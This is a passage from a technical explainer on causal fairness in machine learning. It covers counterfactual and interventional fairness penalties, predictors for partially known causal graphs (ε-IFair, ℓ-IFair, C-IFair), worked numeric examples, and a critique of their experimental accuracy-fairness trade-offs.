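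fair prediction = unconstrained prediction − Θ·G/E[G²],

and the cost is Θ²/E[G²]. To allow an effect of t, we replace Θ by Θ − t in both formulas.

If every path is forbidden, G is 1/P(A = 1 | causes of A) for people with A = 1 and −1/P(A = 0 | causes of A) for people with A = 0. In the running example, Θ is 1 and G is 2 for men and −2 for women, so E[G²] is 4. The formula lowers men's predictions by 1/2 and raises women's by 1/2, which gives the earlier fair predictor, N + D − 2A + 1/2. This raises the mean squared error by 1/4. Allowing a gap of g gives the curve at the start of this section.

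The formula constrains only an average, and one of Nabi and Benkeser's examples illustrates the danger. A background variable x, spread evenly between −2 and 2, influences both A and the outcome. The probability that A = 1 is eˣ/(1 + eˣ), and the expected outcome is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.75A. Predicting for everyone as if A were 0 removes the effect of A but adds 0.28 to the mean squared error, compared with only 0.10 for the formula's predictor.

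It does this by changing predictions most for people who are unusual for their group. At x = 2, only 12% of people have A = 0. The formula raises their predictions by 1.12 and lowers those of the other 88% by 0.15. The prediction for someone with A = 0 was 0.75 below that for a person with A = 1 and the same x, and is now 0.52 above it. At x = 0, the prediction for someone with A = 0 is still 0.22 below. These differences average to zero over the population, so the predictor satisfies the constraint.

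This gains almost nothing here, although Nabi and Benkeser present it as a targeted correction. The predictor 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.75·P(A = 1 | x) uses only x, a non-descendant of A, so it is exactly fair and treats everyone with the same x alike. It adds 0.107 to the error, compared with 0.100 for the formula's predictor. The small difference is a reason to check how much error a stricter constraint would add before settling for one on an average effect.

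In practice, the probabilities in G are estimates. If one of them is close to zero, the correction for the people it applies to becomes very large and unreliable. When some paths are acceptable, G also depends on the distributions of the mediators. Nabi and Benkeser construct estimators of Θ that remain consistent even if some of the fitted models are wrong, which reduces the risk of error but does not remove it.

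### Penalties on direct effects

All of the closed-form predictors above use A as an input. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Removing Direct Effects through Regularization*, need A only during training. They minimise

(1 − λ) × loss + λ × penalty,

with λ between 0 and 1. This is the penalty form with a weight of λ/(1 − λ), so the largest value they try, 0.975, corresponds to a weight of 39.

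Their target is the *controlled direct effect*, the change in the expected outcome when A changes and every other feature stays fixed. A predictor without access to A can still pick up this effect through proxies, as N + D + p(D) did in the example with the biased supervisor.

At each training step, the method regresses the current predictions on A and on the *propensity score*, the probability that A = 1 given a person's features. The penalty increases if the predictions depend on A among people with the same score, or if they follow the score more closely than a corrected outcome does. The correction subtracts half of the direct effect from one group's outcomes and adds half to the other's. For the biased supervisor, the corrected outcome is N + D + 1/2 + e, so the predictor can keep D but must drop p(D).

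Di Stefano and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with ten features that A did not influence, four through which A indirectly affected the outcome, and two proxies that A influenced but that had no effect on the outcome. As λ increased, the weights on the proxies approached zero, and the other weights stayed close to the pattern in the equation that generated the data. A penalty on the squared gap in mean predictions produced very different weights. This is expected because a predictor that cannot use A can close the mean gap only by shrinking the weights on the six influenced features or making their contributions to the gap offset one another.

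Removing the direct effect does not limit A's total influence and can even increase it, as it did when the supervisor marked men down. This kind of penalty is therefore suitable only if every indirect path is acceptable.

These methods compare two values of A, which is awkward for a continuous attribute such as age. Edström and colleagues penalise slopes instead. They first train an unconstrained neural network and then adjust it to minimise

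loss + λ₁ × (size of the slope along forbidden paths) + λ₂ × (change in the slopes along allowed paths),

where the loss is the distance from the original network's predictions.

The λ₂ term also addresses the proxy problem, by penalising changes in the allowed slopes. In a simulation with linear effects, when only the forbidden slope was penalised, the network shifted the sensitive attribute's influence onto two correlated variables. Adding the λ₂ term reduced this shift, with some loss of accuracy.

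Edström and colleagues prove that a predictor can exactly satisfy both requirements only if the allowed variable has the same effect on the outcome at every value of the sensitive attribute. Suppose an extra unit of strength raises performance by two points for older workers and one point for younger workers. A predictor that ignores age must use a single slope for strength, which will be wrong for at least one group. In a second simulation with such effects, reducing the violation of one requirement increased the violation of the other.

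### Several candidate models

Experts who agree on the data may still disagree about the causal model. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) describes a university that wants to predict which students will graduate on time. In one model, race affects whether students need a job, and a job leaves less time for study. In another, race also affects study time directly. A predictor that is counterfactually fair in one model may be unfair in the other, and sometimes only a constant prediction is exactly fair in both.

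Russell and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. A predictor satisfies *(ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness* if, given a person's record, their actual and counterfactual predictions differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If the model determines the counterfactual exactly, δ is zero. For training, they add up the violations in all the candidate models:

minimise loss + λ × Σ over models of the average of max(0, |Ŷ(a) − Ŷ(a′)| − ε).

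The penalty is zero for differences below ε and then grows in proportion to the excess, as the absolute penalty does. The limit applies to each person, so one person's advantage can't offset another's disadvantage, as it could under a limit on the average effect.

Making a predictor fair under several causal models can still greatly reduce its accuracy. Suppose everyone agrees that the men in the applicant pool are 2 units stronger on average, but sex causes the whole difference in one model and only half of it in another, where the other half comes from who chooses to apply. Changing a person's sex then changes the prediction N + wD + vA + c by 2w + v in the first model and by w + v in the second. Exact fairness in both requires w and v to be zero, which leaves the non-descendant predictor, with an error of 2.25.

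With ε = 0.1, the largest possible weight on strength is w = 0.2, with v = −0.3, which gives an error of 1.84. If the company had to satisfy only the model that attributes the whole difference to sex, the same tolerance would allow the error to fall to 1.20. Most of the accuracy lost here is due to disagreement about the model, not to the fairness requirement itself.

The method also needs a finite list of fully specified candidate models. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NIPS objected that, because someone has to supply this list, the predictor is not really learned "without knowing the true causal model". A partly directed graph can represent a very large number of causal graphs, and it does not specify the equations for any of them.

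## Trading accuracy against fairness when the graph is only partly known

Measuring unfairness during training usually requires a causal graph, but the graph is often incomplete, because data can show that two variables are related without showing which one influences the other. A company that wants to limit unfairness then has to decide how to treat the arrows whose direction it doesn't know.

### Why data leave some edges undirected

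Suppose measured strength D and an applicant's lifting record L satisfy L = D + noise, where D and the noise are independent standard normal variables. The equation D = L/2 + noise, where the noise is independent of L and has variance 1/2, gives the same joint distribution. We therefore can't determine from any amount of data on D and L whether strength affects the record or the record affects strength.

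A third variable sometimes helps. Suppose sex and the lifting record are related across all applicants but unrelated among equally strong applicants. The graphs A → D → L, A ← D ← L and A ← D → L all imply this pattern. Under A → D ← L, sex and the record are instead unrelated overall but related among equally strong applicants, because a woman is more likely than a man to have needed a lot of lifting experience to reach a given strength. Data can therefore distinguish A → D ← L from the other three graphs, but not those three from one another.

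A *v-structure* is a pattern such as A → D ← L, where two variables with no edge between them both point to a third. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, two graphs imply the same conditional independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. A *Markov equivalence class* consists of all the graphs that imply the same conditional independences.

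A *completed partially directed acyclic graph*, or CPDAG, represents the whole class. An edge has an arrow if it points the same way in every graph in the class, and no arrow otherwise. The CPDAG for the three graphs above is A – D – L.

Two common ways to estimate a CPDAG are the PC algorithm, which tests which pairs of variables become independent given others, and greedy equivalence search, which compares how well different graphs fit the data. Extra assumptions can settle the directions a CPDAG leaves undetermined. For instance, if an effect is linear and the noise is not normal, usually only one direction leaves noise that is independent of the cause. But directions inferred this way may be wrong if the assumptions don't hold.

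Background knowledge can also orient edges. Strength does not change anyone's sex, so the first edge must be A → D. The second must then be D → L, because L → D would create a v-structure that the data have ruled out. *Meek's rules* orient every edge whose direction follows from the bans on new v-structures and cycles. When no more edges can be oriented, the result is a *maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graph*, or MPDAG. A CPDAG is an MPDAG without background knowledge, and a fully directed graph is an MPDAG without undirected edges.

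### Definite and possible descendants

Sex is an easy case because nothing else in the company's records could cause it. Disability is harder. Suppose it is related to how much an applicant exercises and to how long they have been out of work. Disability can limit exercise, but too little exercise can also lead to disability. Disability can keep people out of work, but long unemployment can also damage their health. Exercise and time out of work both affect a stamina test, and they are unrelated among people with the same disability status. Three graphs are then possible:

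1. Disability affects both exercise and time out of work.
2. Exercise affects disability, which affects time out of work.
3. Time out of work affects disability, which affects exercise.

Exercise and time out of work cannot both be causes of disability, because that would be a v-structure.

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Wei and colleagues (2022) call a variable a *definite descendant* of A if it descends from A in every possible graph, a *possible descendant* if it does so in only some, and a *definite non-descendant* if it does so in none. Here exercise and time out of work are possible descendants of disability, and an unrelated written test is a definite non-descendant. The stamina test is a definite descendant because exercise and time out of work both affect it, and disability affects at least one of them in each of the three graphs. This holds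 even though no single path from disability to the test is directed in all three graphs.

Zuo and colleagues generalize this reasoning into a test that avoids listing all the graphs. To classify a variable T, the test finds the neighbours of A through which A might influence T, considering only paths where no edge joins two non-consecutive variables. If there are no such neighbours, T is a definite non-descendant. If A has an arrow to one of them, or if two of them have no edge between them, T is a definite descendant. Otherwise T is a possible descendant. The running time for each T is at most proportional to the number of A's neighbours that could be its effects times the number of edges in the graph.

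Their strict predictor, "Fair", uses only definite non-descendants. If the graph is right, it is counterfactually fair, and therefore also interventionally fair without admissible attributes. In the disability example, it can use only the written test. It excludes the stamina test, even though the part of the result that disability does not influence may be informative. It also excludes exercise and time out of work, though one of them may be a non-descendant. In the simulations of Zuo and colleagues, most of the lost accuracy came from excluding definite descendants such as the stamina test, which this approach would require even with a known graph.

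The relaxed predictor, "FairRelax", also uses the possible descendants. In the disability example, it is certain to use at least one actual descendant, because it uses both exercise and time out of work, which are not both causes of disability.

If A has no causes in the graph, every other variable is known to be either a descendant or a non-descendant of A. The strict predictor can then use every true non-descendant, as if the whole graph were known. Zuo and colleagues regard this as the usual case for attributes such as sex. The exact condition, which they proved in 2024, is weaker. A must have no undirected edges, so it may have causes as long as we know that they are causes.

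The 2022 paper does not try to offset the influence of A on its descendants, as N + D − 2A does in the running example. Offsetting can work, according to the paper, but counterfactual fairness would then depend on structural equations that generally cannot be tested. Offsetting is more practical for interventional fairness, which does not depend on those equations.

### Adding the prediction to the graph

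The method that Zuo and colleagues published in 2024, ε-IFair, lets the predictor use every variable, including A and its descendants. Its name refers to ε-approximate interventional fairness, but in training it uses the penalty form, with a weight λ. It proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate a partly directed graph over A and the other attributes, leaving out the outcome Y, and add background knowledge.
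2. Add the prediction Ŷ to the graph, with an arrow to it from every variable.
3. Check whether the graph determines the distributions under intervention.
4. Fit a model of how the variables depend on their causes.
5. Use this model to simulate records under each intervention on A.
6. Train a neural network on the real records, with a penalty on the difference between its predictions for the simulated groups.

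A hidden cause shared only by Y and one other variable, such as U in the running example, does no harm because the first step leaves out Y.

The second step works because the company chooses the predictor and so knows its inputs. An arrow from a variable to Ŷ means only that the predictor may use that variable, and training can still give it no weight.

The step needs a proof, however. Ŷ has no observed values before training, so a discovery algorithm cannot include it when estimating the graph. Adding it afterwards might trigger Meek's rules and orient other edges, which would rule out possibilities that the data leave open. Zuo and colleagues prove that this never happens. Because no arrow leaves Ŷ, any Meek rule that involves Ŷ can orient only an edge that touches Ŷ. The original edges therefore stay as they were, and the enlarged graph is still a valid MPDAG.

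### When the graph determines the effect

Let S consist of A and the admissible attributes. The distribution of Ŷ under an intervention on S has a unique formula if and only if no undirected edge connects a variable in S to one outside S.

In the disability example, intervening on disability changes the distribution of exercise if disability affects exercise, but not if exercise affects disability. Both graphs fit the data equally well, so no formula based only on the data can give the correct effect of the intervention under both.

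Undirected edges elsewhere don't prevent us from simulating an intervention on the sensitive attribute. Suppose sex A affects both strength D and height H, and we don't know which of the two affects the other. To simulate do(A = a), we need only the joint distribution of D and H among people of sex a. We can draw strength first and then height given strength, or the other way round, and get the same distribution.

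The general formula treats variables that undirected edges join together as a single block:

f(ŷ | do(s)) = ∫ f(ŷ | v) · ∏ f(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ) dv′.

Here v is a full record, v′ is the part of it outside S, and the product runs over the blocks in v′. Each factor is the distribution of one block given the variables that have arrows into it, where any variables in S are set to s. In the credit data of Zuo and colleagues, for example, a borrower's income, home status and length of employment form one block.

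Declaring an attribute admissible can make the condition harder to meet. Suppose A is sex, height is H = A + noise with variance 1, and strength is D = H + A + noise with variance 3. A model in which strength affects height instead, with H = A/2 + D/4 + noise, fits the data equally well. With no admissible attributes, sex raises height by 1 in either model. If strength is admissible and we hold it fixed, sex raises height by 1 in the first model but by 1/2 in the second. The company then has to know the direction of the edge between height and strength, which doesn't matter when no attribute is admissible.

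At the other extreme, if every attribute except A is admissible, the distribution of predictions comes from applying the predictor to each record, so neither simulation nor a causal graph is needed.

The graph is also unnecessary for measuring unfairness if A has no causes in it and there are no admissible attributes. Interventional fairness then amounts to demographic parity, as the first section explained, so the company can compare the predictions for the actual groups. Zuo and colleagues do this in one of their tests, splitting the test records of a student dataset by sex. For an attribute like sex, a partly directed graph therefore matters mainly when there are admissible attributes or when someone wants to identify the non-descendants.

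### Simulating the interventions

When the graph satisfies the condition, ε-IFair estimates each factor in the formula from the data. For the synthetic data, Zuo and colleagues fit normal distributions whose parameters depend on the parents. For the real data, they use frequency tables for discrete variables and *mixture density networks* for continuous ones. These neural networks output a combination of several normal distributions, which can fit more irregular shapes than a single normal distribution can.

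For each value a of A, the method then sets A to a, sets any admissible attributes to their chosen values, and draws the remaining blocks in causal order. For the student data, this produced 395 simulated records per sex, as many as there were real students. The simulated records contain no outcomes, so they affect only the penalty, and the prediction loss comes from the real records.

At each training step, the network makes predictions for the simulated groups, and the penalty depends on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups' predictions. In the running example, the simulation draws D from a normal distribution centred on 0 for women and on 2 for men. With a large enough λ and successful training, the network should therefore approach N + D − 2A + 1/2, the best fair predictor. The subtraction of 2A doesn't have to be built in, because it makes the simulated predictions match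 with the least loss of accuracy.

The company has to choose which values of the admissible attributes to check. Zuo and colleagues focus on one setting at a time, and in their experiments they fix each admissible attribute at its mean. A predictor that is fair at the means could still be unfair at other values. They suggest averaging the penalty over several values, which reduces this problem.

If an undirected edge connects A or an admissible attribute to another variable, ε-IFair lists the valid ways to orient such edges. Each orientation gives a partly directed graph with its own formula. The method calculates the unfairness for each graph and penalises the average. The four examples that Zuo and colleagues tested had 2, 4, 2 and 9 valid graphs.

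### Listing the possible causes of the sensitive attribute

Li and colleagues' method, which later work calls ℓ-IFair, calculates every effect of A that the graph allows and penalises the worst, so it does not require the graph to determine a single effect.

Calculating the effect of A on predictions doesn't require listing every graph, because the direct causes of A are enough. If we compare people who have the same values of these causes but different values of A, any systematic difference in their predictions comes from A. This method is called *back-door adjustment*. Two graphs in which A has the same direct causes therefore give the same effect, even if they differ elsewhere.

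To find the possible sets of causes, the method looks only at the variables that share an undirected edge with A. It takes a subset of them and turns their edges into arrows towards A, and A's other undirected edges into arrows away from A. In a CPDAG, the subset is possible if every two of its members share an edge, since otherwise they would form a new v-structure. With background knowledge, the method also checks that no variable that A would affect has an arrow to a member of the subset, since such an arrow would create a cycle.

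This can save a lot of computation. If A has ten such neighbours with no edges among them, at most one can be a cause, so there are only 11 possible sets. In the worst case for this method, all ten share undirected edges with one another and there are 1,024 sets, compared with almost 40 million graphs, since the 11 variables could be in any causal order.

In the disability example, the sets are "no causes", "exercise" and "time out of work". For each set, ℓ-IFair fits a model of the *propensity*, the probability that A = 1 given those causes. It then weights each person's prediction by 1 divided by the probability of their actual value of A.

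Suppose half the applicants exercise, and 10% of exercisers and 30% of non-exercisers have a disability. A simple predictor scores exercisers 1 and non-exercisers 0. The average score is 0.25 among people with a disability and 0.56 among the others. If disability has no causes, everyone within a group gets the same weight, and the effect of disability on the score is the full difference of −0.31.

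If exercise is a cause of disability, an applicant with a disability gets a weight of 10 if they exercise and 3.3 if they don't. The weights raise the average score among applicants with a disability to 0.5 and lower it to 0.5 among those without one, so the estimated effect is zero. If time out of work is the cause, the effect is again −0.31, because time out of work is unrelated to exercise within each group. The same predictor is therefore fair in one possible graph and unfair in the other two, and more data would not settle which graph is right.

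### Penalising the worst estimate

Li and colleagues want to limit the effect for each person. Write τᵢ for the estimated effect of A on person i's prediction under one set of causes. The method tolerates effects up to a threshold C and penalises only the excess, which it represents with a *slack variable* ξᵢ ≥ 0:

−C − ξᵢ ≤ τᵢ ≤ C + ξᵢ.

If C is 0.1 and three people have effects of 0.05, 0.3 and −0.2, the smallest possible slacks are 0, 0.2 and 0.1, with an average of 0.1. Without slack variables, a single person whose effect exceeded C would violate the constraint. The training objective is

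minimise prediction loss + λ × the largest average slack over all possible sets of causes.

This is a *min-max* problem, because the predictor is trained to minimise an objective that contains a maximum. Training alternates between re-estimating the effects of A on the current predictions under each set of causes, and changing the predictor to reduce its loss and the largest penalty. The tolerance C has the same role as ε in the method of Russell and colleagues, but Li and colleagues take the candidate models from the graph instead of asking experts for a list.

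To estimate the effect of A for individuals, the method calculates a weighted prediction for each person, gives it a minus sign if A = 0, and fits a model that predicts this signed value from the person's features. The average of the signed values over the whole population is the effect of A, but the fitted values are not the effects for individuals if the features include descendants of A.

The penalty would treat a predictor that gives everyone the same score as very unfair. Suppose every applicant in the running example gets a score of 5. Half the applicants are men, so each weight is 2, and the signed value is 10 for men and −10 for women. Among people with a measured strength of 3, about 98% are men, so a flexible model would estimate an effect of about 9.6 for this group. The true effect is zero, since nobody's score depends on sex. Fitting the effects from only the possible causes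 of A would avoid this error. Limiting the population average would too, though this would protect individuals less.

### Grouping variables

Both ε-IFair and ℓ-IFair start from a graph over individual variables, which is hard to estimate when there are many variables. A discovery algorithm may need many independence tests, and an early mistake can lead to others. Chikahara therefore groups the variables into clusters and estimates a graph over the clusters. In a hiring problem, one cluster might contain two physical test scores and another two medical results. The method, C-IFair, doesn't require knowledge of the causal structure inside a cluster.

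One cluster affects another if any variable in the first affects any variable in the second. The user has to choose clusters that don't form a cycle. Suppose a company puts strength and current exercise in one cluster, and the lifting record and old injuries in another. Strength affects the lifting record and old injuries affect exercise, so the two clusters affect each other, forming a cycle that the theory doesn't allow.

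Clusters also change what the arrows imply about independence. Suppose sex affects strength, schooling affects written test scores, and the two effects are unrelated. If strength and the test score form one cluster, both sex and schooling point to it. If the cluster were a single variable, this would be a v-structure, and fixing that variable would make sex and schooling related. Here they stay unrelated even if we fix the whole cluster.

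The discovery algorithm that Chikahara uses, developed by Anand and colleagues, therefore labels each chain of three clusters. The label records whether the outer two are related only when the middle one varies freely, only when we fix it, or in neither case. Further marks record exceptions that come from paths inside clusters.

C-IFair uses these labels to list the possible causes of the sensitive cluster. Two clusters without an edge between them can now both be causes, but only if the label indicates that fixing the sensitive cluster would not make them related. As with individual variables, the choice of causes must not create a cycle.

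Adjusting for the causes may not be enough to guarantee a valid adjustment under the rules for clusters. If one of them carries a mark for an exceptional connection, the algorithm follows the paths that lead away from it and adds further clusters to adjust for. If it still can't confirm that the adjustment is valid, it splits the problematic clusters into individual variables and estimates the graph again. In the worst case, this continues until no clusters are left, which leaves an ordinary CPDAG. The algorithm returns a list of *adjustment cluster sets*, at least one of which is valid for the true graph.

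For each set, C-IFair estimates the probability of every combination of sensitive and admissible values and weights the real records accordingly. It therefore compares whole distributions, like ε-IFair, but doesn't have to simulate records. However, the sensitive and admissible attributes must be discrete, and rare combinations get large, unreliable weights. Chikahara's synthetic tests with admissible attributes use three binary sensitive variables and three binary admissible ones, which makes 64 combinations, with an average of about 62 of the 4,000 training records in each.

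### An affordable penalty

Computing the obvious penalty would require calculating the MMD between every pair of sensitive groups, for every combination of admissible values and every adjustment set. Chikahara reduces this computation in two ways.

First, C-IFair compares each group with the average of all the groups. This average is a *barycentre*, but a simpler one than the Wasserstein barycentre that gives the accuracy lost to demographic parity, because it mixes the distributions in equal shares. For squared distances, comparing each group with the average gives the same total as comparing every pair, divided by the number of groups. For example, if three groups have mean predictions of 0, 1 and 5, the squared differences between pairs add up to 1 + 16 + 25 = 42, and the squared differences from the overall mean of 2 add up to 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. The same identity holds for squared MMD, so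 eight groups require eight comparisons instead of 28.

Second, C-IFair uses *random Fourier features* instead of comparing every prediction with every other. It passes each prediction through 128 randomly chosen cosine functions and averages each function's outputs within each group. The squared distance between two groups' lists of averages approximates their squared MMD. With 4,000 records, this takes about half a million operations instead of 16 million. The reduction is smaller in practice because training uses batches of 256 records, each of which takes about 33,000 operations instead of 66,000.

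Finally, the method has to take the largest penalty over all the adjustment sets. A plain maximum is awkward in training because it can jump from one set to another, so Chikahara uses a smooth substitute called *Mellowmax*. For penalties g₁, …, g_M it is

(1/ω) · log of the average of exp(ω·gₘ),

with ω = 10. Mellowmax always lies between the average and the maximum, and for small penalties it is much closer to the average. If two sets give penalties of 0.02 and 0.07, the average is 0.045 and Mellowmax is 0.048. C-IFair therefore behaves like a true worst-case method only when the penalties differ by a good deal more than 0.1, or when ω is larger.

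### How the methods compare

| | ε-IFair | ℓ-IFair | C-IFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph over | Variables | Variables | Clusters |
| Undirected edges at A | Needs extra orientations | Allowed | Allowed |
| Models to fit besides the predictor | Distribution of each block | Propensity and effects for each set of causes | Propensity for each adjustment set |
| What it limits | Difference between distributions | Estimated effects on individuals | Difference between distributions |
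| When arrows are unknown | Average | Maximum | Smoothed maximum |
| Uses background knowledge | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

All three assume that the variables have no hidden common causes and that the discovery algorithm finds the right graph. Even then, none guarantees exact fairness, because they all rely on penalties and on estimates from limited data. The strict predictor, which uses only definite non-descendants, does guarantee it, without estimating any effects.

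ℓ-IFair and C-IFair can provide an upper limit on unfairness. If the list of adjustment sets includes a valid one, the true unfairness is no greater than the largest value over the list, apart from estimation error. This limit applies to the exact maximum, but mellowmax can be lower than that by up to log(M)/ω, which is 0.42 for 64 sets, the largest number in one of Chikahara's tests. The company can easily fix this by calculating the exact maximum on separate data after training.

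An average gives a weaker limit. If the average unfairness over M graphs is 0.1, the unfairness in any one of them could be as high as M times 0.1, or 0.9 with nine graphs.

### Average or worst case?

The choice also changes the predictor. Let A be 1 for applicants without a disability and 0 for those with one, in equal numbers. Let X be exercise, normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 2 for the first group and 0 for the second. Performance is Y = N + X + e. If disability affects exercise, changing A from 0 to 1 raises the prediction N + X by 2. If exercise affects disability, changing A doesn't change the prediction.

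Suppose the company uses a linear predictor and wants to limit the gap in mean predictions to 0.5. It can apply the limit to the average of the two absolute gaps or to the larger gap.

| Limit of 0.5 on | Best predictor | Gap if disability affects exercise | Gap if exercise affects disability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | N + X | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The average gap | N + X/2 + 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
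| The larger gap | N + X/2 − A/2 + 3/4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.81 |

The average limit allows a gap of 1 in the first graph because the gap in the second is zero. The worst-case limit holds in both graphs, but it raises the error by a further 0.31. Under this limit, the predictor also gives applicants without a disability a worse score than equally active applicants with one. If exercise affects disability, this creates a gap that the unconstrained predictor does not have.

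The two approaches give the same result when exact fairness is required. An average of absolute gaps is zero only if every gap is zero, so in this example both limits lead to N + 1, with an error of 3. The results differ less if the average uses squared gaps, because squaring gives large violations more weight. Limiting the average squared gap to 0.25 leads to gaps of 0.65 and −0.29 and an error of 1.74.

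Averaging is reasonable if the weights reflect how likely each graph is. But ε-IFair weights all the graphs equally, and their number depends on details irrelevant to the effect in question. In the original disability example, disability affects exercise in two of the three graphs. If disability had one more neighbour with an undirected edge, unrelated to the other two among people with the same disability status, disability would affect exercise in three of four graphs. The implied probability of this effect would rise from 67% to 75% without any new evidence about it.

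If the fairness requirement is firm, the worst case is the better choice. Only one graph is true, and a gap of zero in another graph doesn't help applicants who face a gap of 1 in the true one. However, one far-fetched graph can then determine how much accuracy the company gives up.

Background knowledge is the natural remedy, since every arrow experts can supply removes graphs from the list. C-IFair does not use such knowledge, which is a real limitation. A cluster graph may leave the edge between sex and education undirected, and the method would then penalise a predictor for unfairness in a graph where education changes people's sex. Chikahara suggests using background knowledge in future work. Until then, a user could remove the impossible sets of causes by hand before training.

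## What experiments show about the cost

The formulas for accuracy loss assume unlimited data and exact fairness, but predictors in experiments learn from limited data and usually stay somewhat unfair. The results therefore show how much accuracy a method lost and how much unfairness it removed, which is not quite the same as the minimum loss needed for exact fairness. In the newest experiments, Chikahara tested C-IFair, the method for graphs over clusters, on three public datasets and simulated data.

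### Income, credit and course results

The Adult dataset covers 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The sensitive attributes are gender and race. The German credit dataset covers 1,000 borrowers, and the task is to classify each as a good or bad risk. The sensitive attributes are gender and age. OULAD, the Open University Learning Analytics Dataset, covers 32,593 students, and the task is to predict who will pass a course. The sensitive attribute is disability.

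Chikahara measured accuracy by the AUC (also called the AUROC), on which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Unfairness was measured by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the predictions under different interventions. The true causal graphs for these datasets are unknown, so Chikahara used graphs from earlier studies to measure unfairness and identify the non-descendants. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

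| Predictor | Adult: AUC | Adult: unfairness | German: AUC | German: unfairness | OULAD: AUC | OULAD: unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.874 | 0.030 | 0.762 | 0.173 | 0.697 | 0.061 |
| Unaware | 0.805 | 0.018 | 0.695 | 0.101 | 0.654 | 0.004 |
| ε-IFair | 0.812 | 0.015 | 0.756 | 0.082 | 0.641 | 0.005 |
| ℓ-IFair | 0.764 | 0.015 | 0.750 | 0.151 | 0.639 | 0.003 |
| C-IFair | 0.829 | 0.014 | 0.760 | 0.065 | 0.660 | 0.001 |
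| Non-descendant | 0.709 | 0 | 0.582 | 0 | 0.628 | 0 |

Subtracting each AUC from that of the unconstrained predictor gives the accuracy lost.

| | Adult | German | OULAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC lost by dropping descendants | 0.165 | 0.180 | 0.069 |
| AUC lost by C-IFair | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Unfairness that C-IFair removed | 53% | 62% | 98% |

Dropping the descendants greatly reduces accuracy in all three datasets. In the German data, the non-descendant predictor barely distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones. C-IFair keeps much more accuracy, but it is not exactly fair, so its losses don't show how much accuracy exact fairness would sacrifice. The OULAD result gives the closest estimate, because C-IFair removed almost all the measured unfairness there. It lost about half as much AUC as dropping the descendants did.

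In the other two datasets, the remaining unfairness matters more. In the running example, removing the first half of the gap causes only a quarter of the total accuracy loss, and the same may be roughly true here. Results from a method that stops halfway can therefore greatly understate the accuracy lost under exact fairness. It is also unclear how much unfairness C-IFair removed. Chikahara defines the measure as a distance, but the identity it relies on holds only for squared distances. If the reported figures are squares, the distance itself fell by only 39% in the German data and 32% in Adult.

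### How firm these differences are

AUC varies more across runs in the German data than in Adult. The unconstrained predictor's standard deviation is 0.060 in the German data and 0.004 in Adult, and C-IFair's is 0.061 and 0.021. If we treat the 20 runs as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two predictors is about 0.019 in the German data and 0.005 in Adult. The loss of 0.045 in Adult is therefore clearly more than noise. The loss of 0.002 in the German data could be noise, though the true loss could plausibly be as high as 0.04. The OULAD loss of 0.037 has a standard error of about 0.007.

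These standard errors measure only the variation between runs on the same records. A new sample of 1,000 German borrowers or a different causal graph could change the results.

The unaware predictor lost more AUC than C-IFair in every dataset and was less fair. As the running example showed, a predictor that can use A has an advantage because it can subtract A's influence from other variables. But the loss in Adult is suspiciously large. Leaving out only gender and race reduced the AUC by 0.069, and the standard deviation was 0.049, twelve times the unconstrained predictor's. Some of the training runs may have gone badly.

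The ranking of the three constrained methods is less certain than it looks in the table, because each appears at only one point on its trade-off curve. Chikahara used separate validation data to choose C-IFair's penalty weight from 11 values between 0 and 20, and chose ε-IFair's from the range its inventors had used, but ran ℓ-IFair with its default setting. In Adult, ℓ-IFair and ε-IFair are equally unfair, so ε-IFair's higher AUC is a real advantage at that point. In the German data, ℓ-IFair is more accurate than the unaware predictor but much less fair than C-IFair, though a larger penalty weight might have changed that.

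### Simulated data

With simulated data, the experimenter knows the true graph and can measure unfairness by carrying out the interventions in the model. Chikahara drew random graphs of 15, 30 and 45 variables, grouped the variables in threes, and made one group sensitive. Each setting has 20 datasets of 5,000 records. For the linear models, the table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), with the unfairness in brackets.

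| Predictor | 15 variables | 30 variables | 45 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.523 (0.259) | 0.483 (0.229) | 0.554 (0.081) |
| C-IFair | 0.643 (0.060) | 0.660 (0.056) | 0.669 (0.020) |
| Non-descendant | 0.957 (0) | 0.977 (0) | 1.069 (0) |

C-IFair removed about three quarters of the unfairness. Its increase in error was 22% to 36% of the increase that would have come from dropping the sensitive attribute's causal descendants.

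The non-descendant predictor does very badly here. The noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, so no predictor could have an RMSE below 1 unless Chikahara had rescaled the outcome. If the rescaled outcome has a variance of 1, as is usual, predicting the average for everyone also gives an RMSE of 1, and the non-descendants would be almost useless for prediction.

This is partly a result of the design. Chikahara multiplied the sensitive variables' direct effects on the outcome by five to create unfairness. The original coefficients are between 0.5 and 2 in size, so the enlarged ones are between 2.5 and 10. For a sensitive variable that equals 1 half the time and has no other influence, the formula for the minimum accuracy loss under exact fairness gives an average of about 11, while the noise has a variance of only 1.

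Other experimental choices make the loss of accuracy look small. When Chikahara passed each variable's causes through a sine, cosine or hyperbolic tangent, the predictor using only non-descendants had an RMSE of 1.00 to 1.06. But even the unconstrained predictor had an RMSE of 0.91 to 0.93, so there was little accuracy to lose.

A further test used 30 variables and functions that can grow without limit, such as a mild cubic. It varied the size of the groups, and so the number of sensitive variables. With six sensitive variables, C-IFair cut unfairness from 0.262 to 0.012, while the RMSE rose from 0.434 to 0.680. With two, it cut unfairness only from 0.016 to 0.012, and the RMSE still rose from 0.431 to 0.475. Estimation error is a likely reason for the loss of accuracy when there was so little unfairness to remove, since a penalty computed from noisy estimates can push a nearly fair predictor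 away from the best solution.

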